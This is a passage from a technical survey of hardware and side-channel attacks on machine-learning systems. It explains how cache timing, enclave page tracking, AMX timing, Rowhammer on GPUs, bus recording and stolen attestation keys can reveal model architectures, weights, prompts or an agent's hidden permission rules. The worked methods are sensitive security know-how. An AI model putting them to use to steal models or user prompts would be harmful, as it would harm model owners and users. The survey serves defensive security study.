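The attack also needs chosen inputs, which let the attacker isolate one weight and halve the range with each try. An attacker who knows the inputs but cannot choose them, as with a series of ordinary photographs, learns from each one only whether a sum of hundreds of products was positive. This information accumulates slowly. Even with a single weight, an attacker would need about 2,000 random inputs between 0 and 1 to locate the switch as precisely as ten chosen ones do. If the inputs are secret, the attacker cannot even write down the equations.

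Real memory systems may also blur the signal, because they usually move data in blocks of several values, and one more non-zero output may not change the number of blocks. Wu and colleagues tested this effect on a related attack that uses the counts of non-zero outputs to guess how a network has classified an image. In a simulation with ten possible classes, the attacker guessed correctly 77% of the time with exact counts and 51% with counts visible only in groups of eight. Their attacker already has a copy of the weights, so the result does not directly apply to weight recovery. Blocks would cause little trouble for a neuron with a negative bias, since all its other outputs can be zero and the first non-zero value needs a new block. With a positive bias, one zero among many non-zero outputs would be much easier to miss.

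Wu and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs would work on real systems. But the incentive to use this kind of optimisation is strong. They cite a pruning method that cut the computation for some networks to between a half and a fifth of the original amount.

### Later attacks on accelerators

Most later studies of memory traffic have targeted the network's architecture. *NeuroPlug* (2024) compares four of the best-known attacks and lists only the 2018 attack as recovering parameters. The other three are Cache Telepathy, HuffDuff, and DeepSniffer, which uses the volume of memory reads and writes on GPUs.

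HuffDuff (2023) attacks accelerators that skip zeros, but it still recovers only the architecture. These accelerators store weights and feature maps in compressed form, so the amount of data no longer gives the size of a layer directly, and the equations from 2018 stop working. HuffDuff instead uses the edges of an image. As *SparseLock* (2023) explains, part of the filter hangs over the edge there and contributes nothing to the output. Outputs near the edge can therefore contain a different number of non-zero values from those in the middle, and the chip does fewer multiplications.

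An attacker who can tell how far the edge effect extends into the output can work out the filter's width. Suppose every pixel in the image has the same value and there is enough padding to keep the output as wide as the input. A filter 3 pixels wide then extends past the edge of the image only for the outermost row or column of outputs, while one 5 pixels wide does so for the outermost two. All outputs further in are computed from identical pixels, so they have the same value.

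In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, Weerasena and Mishra (2023) tried to remove the ambiguity that left 24 candidates for AlexNet. A dataflow accelerator consists of many small processing units that have their own memory and pass data directly to each other. It saves energy by reusing each number as much as possible before fetching another. In one common arrangement, a unit keeps a weight until it has finished every multiplication that uses it. In another, it keeps the partial sum of one output until that output is complete.

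Data reuse in an accelerator follows a regular pattern that depends on the layer. For example, in a chain of four units that apply a 2 × 2 filter, three of the inputs for the second step can come from neighbouring units, so the chain has to read only one new value. A larger filter or a longer stride changes how many new values it needs. Weerasena and Mishra used these patterns to recover the full architectures of the image networks LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, but not their weights, and they had to assume typical settings for the pooling layers. The earlier attacks they criticise used only the traffic between main memory and the accelerator. Observing data reuse probably requires closer access to the chip.

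*Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) recovers the hardware configuration of dataflow accelerators built with the FINN framework, but not the network's weights. Knowing the configuration could help someone plan a further attack.

| Attack | Signal | Does it need the chip to skip zeros? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, architecture | Addresses and timing of memory traffic | No | A short list of architectures |
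| Hua and colleagues, weights | Number of writes for chosen inputs | Yes | Ratios of weights to biases |
| Wu and colleagues | Number of non-zero outputs | Yes | The class the network assigned to an input |
| HuffDuff | Edge effects and timing | Yes | Architecture |
| Weerasena and Mishra | Patterns of data reuse | No | Architecture |

### Skipped neurons in language models

Large language models mostly access memory in the same way whatever the input, so people have tended to regard them as resistant to this kind of leak. Optimisations similar to zero pruning are now making their access patterns depend more on the input. When a neuron's output is zero, the weights that the next layer would multiply it by have no effect, and some systems save time by not reading them. In language models that use ReLU or a close variant, a neuron may be active for only a few per cent of tokens.

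In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked a system of this kind running in a TDX-protected virtual machine on an Intel processor. They controlled the host and could tell which neurons were active by watching which memory pages the model used. Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to reconstruct the user's prompts and the model's answers almost perfectly, with text similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%.

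The attack recovered text rather than weights, and the attacker must already have the model's weights to carry it out, because they run candidate words through their own copy and look for the ones that activate the same neurons. Jo and colleagues consider this realistic because many services run a public model or a lightly adapted version of one. The attack still worked when they added a private adaptation that the attacker had not seen, although it needed up to 400 neurons and was somewhat less accurate for one of the models.

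The 2018 weight attack also relied on knowing whether a neuron was active, but the inputs would make it difficult to recover a secret language model's weights this way. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can send a language model only whole tokens, each of which the model turns into a fixed list of numbers. The attacker therefore can't move gradually towards the point where a neuron switches on. They would learn only which side of that point each token falls on, and would also need to know the numbers that the secret model assigns to it.

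## Can software on the same processor recover the weights?

Programs on the same machine share caches and arithmetic circuits, so each affects how fast the others run. An attacker who rents part of a cloud machine can measure these effects, though they can't attach a probe to its memory bus. Researchers have used such timing signals to recover the architecture of large networks and the text people send to language models. They have recovered weights only from small networks, and the most precise attack required control of the operating system.

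### How one program observes another

A cache stores data in lines, usually of 64 bytes. Data from each memory address can go into only one small group of lines, called a set, so programs that use the same set push out each other's data. In Prime+Probe, the attacker's program fills a set with its own data, waits, and reads the data again. A slow read means that another program, probably the victim's, has used the set.

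Flush+Reload is more precise because it targets a single cache line. The attacker removes the line from the cache, waits, and then reads it. A fast read means the victim has loaded it back into the cache. This works only if both programs share one copy of some code or data, such as a software library. According to *Cache Telepathy*, most cloud providers have switched off the memory-saving feature that lets customers share copies.

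A hostile operating system has a cleaner signal than noisy cache timings, because it usually manages an enclave's memory, in pages of 4,096 bytes. If it makes a page unavailable, the program stops when it next needs that page, and the processor reports to the operating system exactly which page was missing.

Execution time is the easiest signal to collect, since the attacker needs only a clock. They can send the network an input and time the reply, or time their own operations on a circuit they share with the network.

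These signals can reveal a weight only if its value changes which addresses the program uses or how long the program takes, because none of them contains the data itself.

### Counting blocks in matrix multiplication

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas published the first version of *Cache Telepathy* in 2018 and described it as the first cache attack on modern neural networks. It targets matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's computation and combines a table of inputs with a table of weights. In a fully connected layer, the table of weights has a row for each input and a column for each neuron. For a convolutional layer, the software flattens each filter into its own row. An attacker who knows the size of the tables therefore knows most of the architecture.

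Large tables don't fit in the cache, so the software multiplies them in blocks. The code of OpenBLAS, a widely used library for this arithmetic, is public, so the attacker can look up the block sizes. The attacker uses the cache to detect when the victim runs the code that copies or multiplies a block, and counts the blocks.

Suppose a full block has 100 rows and the attacker counts five blocks. OpenBLAS divides the leftover rows equally between the last two blocks, so these take less time than the others. If each takes 75% as long as a full block, it has about 75 rows, and the table has 3 × 100 + 2 × 75 = 450 rows.

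This calculation fails when a table has fewer rows than two full blocks, leaving the attacker with only a range. The rules of network design often narrow that range. For one layer of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the measurements showed only that one dimension was between 68 and 384. That dimension had to equal the number of filters in the previous layer times the square of the width of this layer's filters. The attack had measured 118 filters in the previous layer, so a width of 2 would give 472, which is too large. This layer's filters therefore had to be one pixel wide.

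For VGG-16, another image-recognition network, the attack reduced more than 10<sup>35</sup> possible architectures to 16 with OpenBLAS and 64 with MKL, Intel's own library. For ResNet-50, it reduced more than 10<sup>46</sup> possibilities to 512 with OpenBLAS and 6,144 with MKL. The starting numbers depend on what one counts. The 2020 version of *Cache Telepathy* gives only 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> for VGG-16, which equals 352<sup>5</sup>. A single convolutional layer has 352 options (32 possible numbers of filters times 11 possible widths), so the 2020 figure seems to count just one layer from each of the network's five blocks. The attack leaves 16 candidates either way. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas tested it on a four-core workstation, where other programs probably interfered less than they would on a busy cloud server.

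The attack recovered no weights, so the attacker would still have to train the candidates. More careful measurement would not help, because ordinary dense multiplication, like an accelerator without zero pruning, uses the same addresses in the same order whatever the weights are.

*ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that also recovers a network's architecture but not its weights. It targets software that produces a cryptographic proof that a company ran a particular network correctly, without disclosing the network. The program that computes the proof uses the cache in a pattern that depends on the network's layers. From single recordings, the attack identified the type of operation with 98.6% accuracy and its settings, such as filter size, with 93.2% accuracy. It recovered the exact sequence and connections of the layers in ResNet-18 in 83.3% of trials.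 Deng and colleagues explain that the cache pattern depends on the network's dimensions and not on the values of its weights.

### Weights from an enclave's page accesses

An activation function may take different paths through its code depending on the number it receives. Spielman and colleagues exploited this in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's technology for protecting part of a program in an enclave.

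Many activation functions use the exponential function, e<sup>x</sup>. The result is too large for a standard 32-bit number if x is above about 88.72, and too small if x is below about −103.97. The code in Intel's SGX library checks for these cases first and returns early if it finds one. It runs 17 instructions when the result is too large, 18 when it is too small, and considerably more otherwise.

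The function fits in one or two pages, so the page numbers alone would not show which path the program took. But the operating system can also interrupt the enclave after every instruction, and so count how many instructions the program runs on each page before moving to another. A count of 17 means that the neuron's weighted sum was above 88.72.

The attacker can now raise or lower an input until the count changes, using the same kind of binary search as in the zero-pruning attack. That attack gave only ratios because its threshold was zero. Here the attacker has two known thresholds that are not zero, which also fix the scale. Take a neuron with one input, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −0.2. Its sum reaches the upper threshold at an input of 177.84 and the lower one at −207.54:

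177.84w + b = 88.72
−207.54w + b = −103.97

Solving these gives w = 0.5 and b = −0.2. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, so the attacker needs 12 equations. For each equation, the attacker sets ten inputs to random values and searches over values of the remaining one.

Spielman and colleagues tested the attack on a small network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 neurons with the exponential as their activation function, and therefore 1,100 weights and 100 biases. The attack recovered all 1,200. The accuracy depended on how many steps the attacker allowed for each search:

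| Steps per search | Runs of the network | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18,000 | 27% | 15,600% |
| 20 | 24,000 | 0.8% | 450% |
| 25 | 30,000 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 30 | 36,000 | 0.04% | 15% |
| 55 | 66,000 | 0.04% | 15% |

The number of runs is 12 equations × 100 neurons × the number of steps, plus a smaller number to find good starting points. The paper emphasises that the average error was below 1% after 20 steps, but at least one parameter was still badly wrong. Five more steps removed most of this error. The remaining large errors may come from rounding in neurons with very small weights, and a few extra equations per neuron helped. An excerpt from the attack's log shows 1,439 runs in 953 seconds. At that rate, the 24,000 runs for 20 steps would take between four and five hours.

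The attacker doesn't need to see the network's output. Spielman and colleagues say an earlier method that relies on outputs alone needs about 100 queries per parameter. The two methods are only loosely comparable, because the earlier one was designed for networks that classify inputs and produces a copy that behaves similarly, not the original weights.

The first layer contains a little over half of this network's 2,221 parameters. Spielman and colleagues didn't attack its other two layers, which use ReLU. They did try to get past the first layer in a second network. That network multiplies two numbers and uses the sigmoid function, whose output is always between 0 and 1. The attack again recovered the first layer. It found 35 equations for the first neuron of the second layer, when five should have been enough. But the equations did not show whether each sum was positive or negative, so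 the researchers could not solve for the weights.

The sigmoid causes this problem because it never outputs more than 1. An attacker can feed a value of 1,000 into the first layer, but the second layer's sums are usually still too small to reach 88.72. Thresholds closer to zero exist, but they come in matching positive and negative pairs that look the same in the trace.

The attacker must also know the code and the architecture, and be able to send very large inputs. Many systems scale their inputs to a fixed range first, which would rule out the fast search and might leave only partial recovery. The researchers used a microcontroller version of TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning framework. None of the four activation functions they checked in the full version, on an ordinary processor, leaked in this way. In PyTorch, another framework, the sigmoid function leaked but ReLU did not.

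In the microcontroller version, even ReLU leaked if the developer switched off the compiler's optimisations. With the usual settings, the compiler produced code that ran the same instructions for positive and negative sums. Nobody had chosen those instructions for security, so a change of compiler could bring the leak back.

Newer enclaves that protect whole virtual machines may have the same weakness. Researchers have already interrupted both Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent after single instructions. Spielman and colleagues expect their method to work on these enclaves too, but they demonstrated it only on SGX.

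### Zeros from the time a multiplication takes

A program can run the same instructions on the same addresses and still take longer for some values than for others. Some Intel-compatible processors, for example, are slow with subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero. Gongye, Fei and Wahl showed in 2020 that an attacker who knew precisely how long each layer took could use these delays to recover a full model in certain cases, according to Spielman and colleagues.

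That method does not work on Intel's AMX matrix unit, but Dizani and colleagues found that the unit runs faster when more of the values it multiplies are zero. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 clock cycles on average when none of the values in the tables was zero, 45,953 when half of them were, and 38,747 when all of them were. The unit seems to skip zeros, though Intel's documentation does not describe this.

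The THOR attack uses this to find which of a network's weights are zero. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same server, possibly on a different core, sends inputs to the network and times the replies. The attacker needs no special permissions, shared cache or access to the output.

Each test compares a random pattern of zero and non-zero inputs with its opposite. If the weights are 0.5, 0, −1 and 0, for example, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 produce two non-zero products, while the opposite pattern, 0, 1, 0, 1, produces none. The first pattern should therefore take longer. If the difference is large enough, the attacker keeps the slower pattern and records which of its inputs were zero. After many tests, inputs multiplied by a non-zero weight will have been non-zero in most of the patterns kept, compared with about half for inputs multiplied by a zero weight.

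Dizani and colleagues tested this on a single-layer network with 64 weights. After five minutes, the attack classified 60% of the weights correctly. If half the weights are zero, that is not much better than guessing. After 50 minutes, it classified all 64 correctly.

The attacker still doesn't know the values of the non-zero weights. If 32 of the 64 weights are non-zero and the network stores them as 8-bit integers, each could have any of 255 positive or negative values, which leaves about 10<sup>77</sup> possible combinations. If the developer has not pruned the network, few weights may be exactly zero, and the attack would reveal very little. The attack is also slow. At 64 weights per 50 minutes, a model with 7 billion weights would take about 10,000 years, though an attacker might find ways to test many weights at once.

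The timing difference was measurable only when the matrix unit had been idle and had not yet returned to full speed, so a busy server might hide it. In a network with many layers, the reply time combines the time spent in every layer, which would make any one weight's effect harder to isolate. Knowing where the zeros are could still help an attacker who is training a copy by other means, as Rakin suggests, but THOR did not test this.

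The same group found a second leak in AMX, unrelated to the weights. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) showed that parts of the AMX unit switch off when idle and can take up to 20,000 extra cycles to wake up. If the attacker's own multiplication runs quickly, another program on that core must have used the unit recently.

This matters for networks that do different amounts of work for different inputs. Some stop early when they are confident of the answer, and networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. Kalyanapu and colleagues could therefore tell with 81% accuracy whether an input had been in the training data of a network of the type used for language. They could also tell which of several specialised sub-networks had handled an input.

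### Attacks on language models and shared GPUs

Most of the recent software attacks on language models recover text. A model first looks up each token in a table with one row of numbers per token. *I Know What You Said* (2025) uses the processor's cache to detect which rows a model on the same computer is reading. The row number identifies the token, so an attacker can reconstruct the user's prompt and the model's answer, even if a GPU runs the rest of the model. The numbers in each row are weights, but the attack does not reveal them. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) also reconstructs a local model's outputs from cache traces.

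Other attacks on text use a software cache. Language-model services often save the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt to reuse when another prompt begins the same way. If customers share these results, an attacker can test a guess at the start of another customer's prompt by sending it and checking whether the first token of the reply arrives unusually quickly. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reviews several such attacks. One, PromptPeek, succeeded 99% to 100% of the time against a popular serving program. Another, working within realistic limits on time and queries, recovered the name of a disease from a structured prompt in 62% of cases but a description of symptoms in only 13.5%.

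Collecting more data would not help either kind of attack recover the weights. The lookup depends on the token and the saved results depend on the prompt, so the timing would be much the same if the model had different weights. Jo and colleagues' attack on skipped neurons requires the attacker to start with a copy of the weights. They suggest that an attacker without a copy could first try to identify or steal the model by other means, but they leave this to future work.

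Timing on shared GPUs has also revealed how a company has configured its model. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that can take actions such as deleting files. The company's hidden instructions tell the agent whether to ask for permission first. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the hidden instructions affect which ones. From the resulting change in timing, a second program on the same Nvidia A100 could identify with 94% accuracy which of two possible rules was in force.

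The attacker needed the same model, both candidate rules and the exact task to practise on. The measurements also slowed the agent's typical response from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator might well notice. Fu and colleagues did not recover the prompt's text or any weights.

Architecture can leak from GPUs too. *Energon* (2025) used a GPU's power and temperature signals to identify the families of eight language models and eight vision models. As with LeftoverLocals, this is most useful if the model turns out to be public, because a thief targeting a secret model learns only what kind of network to train.

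Rakin concludes in Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can recover the weights of modern models reliably and at scale. The SGX attack is consistent with this, since it recovered 1,200 parameters and a large language model has billions.

*GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips, to read the memory of a GPU that the attacker and the victim shared. It then copied the weights of language models directly, without timing anything the models did. Simple statistics of each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, were enough to identify which family a model came from, even after its owner had trained it further.

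## Can weights be read off memory chips and data buses?

Researchers have read weights from both memory chips and data buses, in each case from models they were running themselves. Software can work out bits in another program's memory by disturbing the memory chip, and a recording device can copy data as it crosses a bus. Encryption stops the simplest attacks of both kinds. But in 2025, researchers tapped the encrypted memory of servers and obtained keys that an attacker could use to trick an owner into handing over the weights.

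### How Rowhammer changes and reveals bits

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, a type of GPU memory. To read any bit, the chip activates its whole row, which slightly speeds up the leakage in the rows on either side. A Rowhammer attack activates a row so often between refreshes that a weak cell nearby loses its charge and its bit flips. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four Nvidia GPUs and found that the minimum number of activations needed to flip a bit was between 12,300 and 15,800, depending on the GPU.

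Most Rowhammer attacks corrupt data in rows the attacker has no permission to use, but bit flips can also reveal data. When an attacker hammers the rows on both sides of a weak cell, the cell flips reliably only if the cells directly above and below it hold the opposite bit. For example, a 0 between two 1s flips, but a 0 between a 0 and a 1 usually does not. An attacker who controls the middle cell can therefore learn about the neighbouring bits by checking whether it has flipped.

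An attack called RAMBleed used this to steal cryptographic keys, but it needed a copy of the secret in both neighbouring rows. Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, found that machine-learning software keeps only one copy of the weights, so they put their own data in the other row. Suppose the weak cell can flip from 0 to 1. The attacker sets it to 0, puts a 1 below it and gets the victim's data into the row above:

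| Victim's bit (above) | Attacker's weak cell | Attacker's bit (below) | After hammering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The cell flips to 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | The cell stays at 0 |

In both cases, the attacker's cell ends up with the same value as the victim's bit. The attacker reads only their own memory, and the weights don't change, so the network keeps working normally.

### Leaking part of a network: DeepSteal

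Rakin and colleagues tested this on a desktop computer with 8 GB of DDR3, an older type of main memory. About 0.017% of the cells were weak enough to flip, an average of between five and six per 4,096-byte page. So the attacker can read only a few bits of a page of weights while it stays in one place in memory.

To read more, the attacker must keep moving the weights next to different weak cells. The attacker's program fills most of the memory, which forces the operating system to move the victim's pages to disk, and then frees selected places for the pages to return to. The attacker also uses the cache, much as in the attacks on architecture, to tell which layer the network is about to run and therefore which weights it will load.

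The main target was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11 million weights, each stored in 8 bits. After about 4,000 rounds of moving and hammering, the attack had recovered the top bit of more than 90% of the weights in almost every layer. It had recovered all 8 bits of 55% to 63% of the weights. This gave the attacker several million exact weights, compared with 1,200 in the attack on Intel's SGX enclave, and required no administrator rights.

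But a network with a third or more of its weights incomplete is not a working copy. Rakin and colleagues point out that changing just tens of well-chosen weights can make a network with millions useless. They therefore used the leaked bits to help train a substitute.

### Why the top bits matter most

Computers commonly store a signed 8-bit number so that the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Take a weight of 90, which is 01011010 in binary. The more leading bits the attacker knows, the narrower the range it could lie in:

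| Known bits | Possible values | Midpoint | Largest possible error at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −128 to 127 | −0.5 | 127.5 |
| 0 | 0 to 127 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| 01 | 64 to 127 | 95.5 | 31.5 |
| 010 | 64 to 95 | 79.5 | 15.5 |
| 01011010 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Knowing only the lowest bit would also halve the number of possible values, from 256 to 128. But if that bit were 0, the remaining values would be all the even numbers from −128 to 126, so the attacker would still not know whether the weight was large or small, or whether it was positive. Rakin and colleagues therefore ignore a lower bit unless they also know every bit above it.

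The attackers divide the weights into three groups. If they know all 8 bits of a weight, they fix it at that value. If they know only the leading bits, they start the weight at the midpoint of its possible range and use a method called Mean Clustering to keep it nearby. If they don't know the top bit, they start the weight at a random value and train it as usual.

Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Mean Clustering adds a penalty to the loss:

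loss = classification error + λ × Σ ‖W − W<sub>mean</sub>‖

W is the table of weights in a layer, W<sub>mean</sub> is the table of midpoints, and the sum covers all the layers. λ controls how strong the penalty is. If the attacker knows that a weight starts with the bits 01, it must lie between 64 and 127. If the substitute currently has it at 70, it is 25.5 below the midpoint of 95.5, so training will tend to increase it unless that makes the answers worse. If a training step takes it down to 60, the method moves it back to 64.

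In the last part of training, Rakin and colleagues remove the penalty and the limits and make only small adjustments. Some weights could then stop matching the leaked bits, so the extraction is approximate even though many of the weights are exact.

### How good was the substitute?

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The researchers compared their substitutes with ones trained by an attacker who knows only the architecture:

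| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original | 93.2% | 93.1% | 90.0% |
| Substitute, architecture only | 72.7% | 72.6% | 70.9% |
| Substitute, top bits only (10.4 days) | 88.7% | 89.4% | 79.8% |
| Substitute, all usable bits (17.3 days) | 89.2% | 88.0% | 84.7% |

The top bits were about 11.5% of the network's bits but provided most of the improvement. Collecting the rest took another week and raised ResNet-18's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The remaining bits helped more with VGG-11, a much larger network with 132 million weights. According to the abstract, the substitutes exceeded 90% accuracy on ResNets. The main results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are just below that, though a later comparison in the same paper gives 90.02% for ResNet-18.

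The substitute for ResNet-18 gave the same answer as the original on about 91% of the test images. The original correctly classified only about 2% of the adversarial examples made with this substitute, compared with 63% of those made with a substitute based on the architecture alone and none of those made with the original's own weights. For VGG-11, the original correctly classified 17% of the adversarial examples when the attack used all usable bits, and 5% when the attacker had the full weights.

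A shorter attack was much less useful. After 1,500 rounds, the top bits improved ResNet-18's substitute only from 72.7% to 77.0%, and using all the leaked bits worked slightly less well than using the top bits alone. Rakin and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too strict when so many bits were still missing. One possible reason is that most trained weights are close to zero, so a midpoint of 63.5 pulls many of them in the wrong direction.

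Results also varied with the task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the leak raised the accuracy of the attacker's copy from 33% to 60%, still ten points below the original. On German road signs, the leak barely affected the copy's accuracy, because the attacker could reach 98.7% without it, using the architecture and some training data. But the leak made the attacker's adversarial examples more effective, reducing the original's accuracy on them from 68% to 44%.

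If an attacker only wants accuracy, better training methods may be a strong alternative to stealing bits. Rakin and colleagues list an accuracy of 93.2% on CIFAR-10 for MixMatch, a method for training with few labelled examples, without leaked weights. Their own attack, DeepSteal, reached 90.4% on the same type of network. They argue that an attacker could combine the two, but they did not test this. The case for DeepSteal is stronger when the attacker wants adversarial examples, because those made with its stolen copy worked almost as well as those made with the original network.

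### What DeepSteal assumes

The attacker must know the network's architecture and run a program on the same computer, whose memory must have enough weak cells. The attacker must map these cells beforehand. They don't need to see the network's answers, but they do need some labelled training data. The CIFAR-10 tests used 4,096 images, about 8% of the original network's training set. Such data is easy to get when the training set is a public image collection, but could be very hard to get when it is private, like a hospital's records.

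The attack also has to push the victim's pages out of memory thousands of times over ten days or more. Giving each cloud customer a fixed share of the memory would probably prevent this, and an operator might notice the disruption. The victim ran on an ordinary processor, with its weights in main memory. If the weights had been in an SGX enclave, the neighbouring row would have contained encrypted bits, which reveal nothing useful about them.

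### From damaging weights to copying them on GPUs

The weights of large networks are usually stored in a GPU's own memory, which Rowhammer attacks did not reach until 2025. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported in *GPUHammer* that they had flipped bits on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, and used the flips to damage weights. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, one flipped bit in a weight's exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale, could greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's top bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

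Later attacks used bit flips to take control of memory instead. Each program on a GPU has a page table, which translates the addresses the program uses into physical locations. The program can reach only the locations in its table. Flipping a single bit in an entry can make it point to a different location, for example 16 MB away. If the attacker has arranged for another of their page tables to be there, they can edit that table and give themselves access to any location in the GPU's memory.

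*GPUBreach* copied the weights of language models this way. The researchers needed about three hours of testing to find each suitable weak cell, but then took control in less than 20 seconds. Copying a model's weights, about 16 GB, took another minute and a half. No other attack described so far obtained nearly as much data, and unlike DeepSteal, *GPUBreach* read every bit directly. The researchers left rebuilding a working model to future work. A thief would have to work out which bytes belong to which layer, though public models of the same family would make this easier.

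Two other attacks from spring 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, took control of the host computer through its GPU. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that both attacks required the IOMMU to be off. This hardware unit limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. GPUBreach took control of the host even with the IOMMU on, by exploiting errors in Nvidia's driver.

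All of these attacks, however, caused so few bit flips that error-correcting code (ECC), which many GPUs support, could repair them. Nvidia advised customers in July 2025 to switch ECC on, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). But some cloud providers leave it off, partly because it can slow a GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory.

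| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Did it succeed with ECC on? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | No | Damaged weights |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | No | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | No | Copied weights; control of the host |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | No | Control of the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Yes | Control of the host |

### How GPUThor got past error correction

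Memory chips defend against Rowhammer by tracking rows that programs activate often and refreshing the rows next to them. Attackers overload this tracking by also activating many decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks activated each decoy about as often as the row that caused the bit flips, so most activations went to decoys. In GPUThor, published in August 2026, Lin and colleagues activated the row that causes the flips 6.6 times as often as in GPUHammer. The most vulnerable GPU they tested, an RTX A5000, had about 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte.

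With so many flips, two or three sometimes land close together. Nvidia's ECC appears to add one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. But the circuit can treat three flips as a single error, "correct" a fourth bit that was fine, and let the program continue with the wrong data.

Lin and colleagues switched on ECC on an A6000 and hammered four banks, which are separate sections of the memory chip. They found 94 double errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one triple error that it missed. The triple error let them change a page table and gain root access, or full administrator control, on the host. Some double errors also worked, and 26 of the 94 were in suitable places. The GPU stops all programs about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double error, but the attack needed less than 1 millisecond. Only the double-error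 method needed the IOMMU to be off.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated control of the GPU's memory but reported no theft of weights. An attacker with that control can read the memory's contents, as GPUBreach had already shown with ECC off. Preparation took about four days on the A6000, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

GPUThor mainly threatens workstations and cloud services that use similar GPUs. The researchers found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the A100 and H100, or on newer models with GDDR6. Their attack with ECC on also assumed a single-user machine, so they did not show that one cloud customer could defeat ECC to reach another's data. *GPUBreach* lists the effect of Nvidia's confidential computing mode as unknown.

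Unlike DeepSteal, none of the GPU attacks in the table reads weights through neighbouring bits. Weak cells are about a quarter as dense on the A5000 as in DeepSteal's test computer, which may be enough for such an attack. An attacker would also have to keep placing their own data next to the victim's weights, which researchers have yet to demonstrate on a GPU.

### Recording the bus between processor and GPU

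In the Hermes attack, published in 2021, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt models from PCIe traffic, and the copies were as accurate as the originals. Unlike DeepSteal, the attack needed no training data to fill in missing weights, because the bus carried all of them in readable form. However, the weights may cross the bus only when the service starts, so someone who starts recording later would see mostly inputs, outputs and commands until the next restart.

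Rakin and colleagues call Hermes an "overt channel" that encrypting the traffic can stop. The original attack therefore no longer works in Nvidia's confidential computing mode, but it could still work on GPUs that lack this mode or have it turned off.

Some information remains visible even with encryption. *GPUBreach* cites research showing that details of the message queues between processor and GPU can leak in confidential mode, though nobody could rebuild a model from these details alone. The ends of the link are a bigger problem, because an attacker who controls the program that loads the weights can read them before the program encrypts them for the GPU.

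### Tapping the memory of confidential servers

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on servers that keep enclaves in encrypted memory. The attacker needs physical access to place an interposer between the processor and its memory chips (SecurityWeek). The equipment cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). Earlier that year, the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks had targeted servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, which current servers use.

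The interposer records only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The servers in these attacks use AES-XTS, which uses the address when encrypting but, unlike the memory encryption described earlier, has no version number.

Suppose a program repeatedly writes either 0 or 1 to an address. The attacker sees two scrambled patterns, and once they know which one stands for 0, they can read every later write to that address. Intel (2025) describes this as building a dictionary from encrypted to unencrypted data, and says it applies to low-entropy data, which has few likely values. Programs that use a cryptographic key can produce such data as they run, and this data may reveal the key.

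The weights are a much worse target for this method. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so one block can hold sixteen 8-bit weights. These have about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible combinations, far too many for a dictionary. The weights also stay the same during inference, so the attacker would not see a useful series of changes.

It is easier to steal the secret attestation key with which a processor signs an enclave's reports, because a valid report persuades the owner to release the weights. The TEE.fail researchers extracted some of these keys from Intel machines that had all the latest updates and still counted as trustworthy. Someone with such a key could steal a model in three steps:

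1. They run an ordinary, unprotected program and use the stolen key to sign a report that it is in a genuine enclave.
2. The model's owner checks the signature, finds it valid and sends the key to the encrypted weights.
3. The program decrypts the weights, and the attacker copies them.

The owner cannot detect the fraud from the signature, because the key that produced it is real. Unless the owner accepts reports only from particular processors, the attacker doesn't need to tap the server that will receive the weights. They could buy another server, extract its key in private and use it elsewhere. They must still persuade the owner to use their machine, so a dishonest cloud provider is the most plausible attacker.

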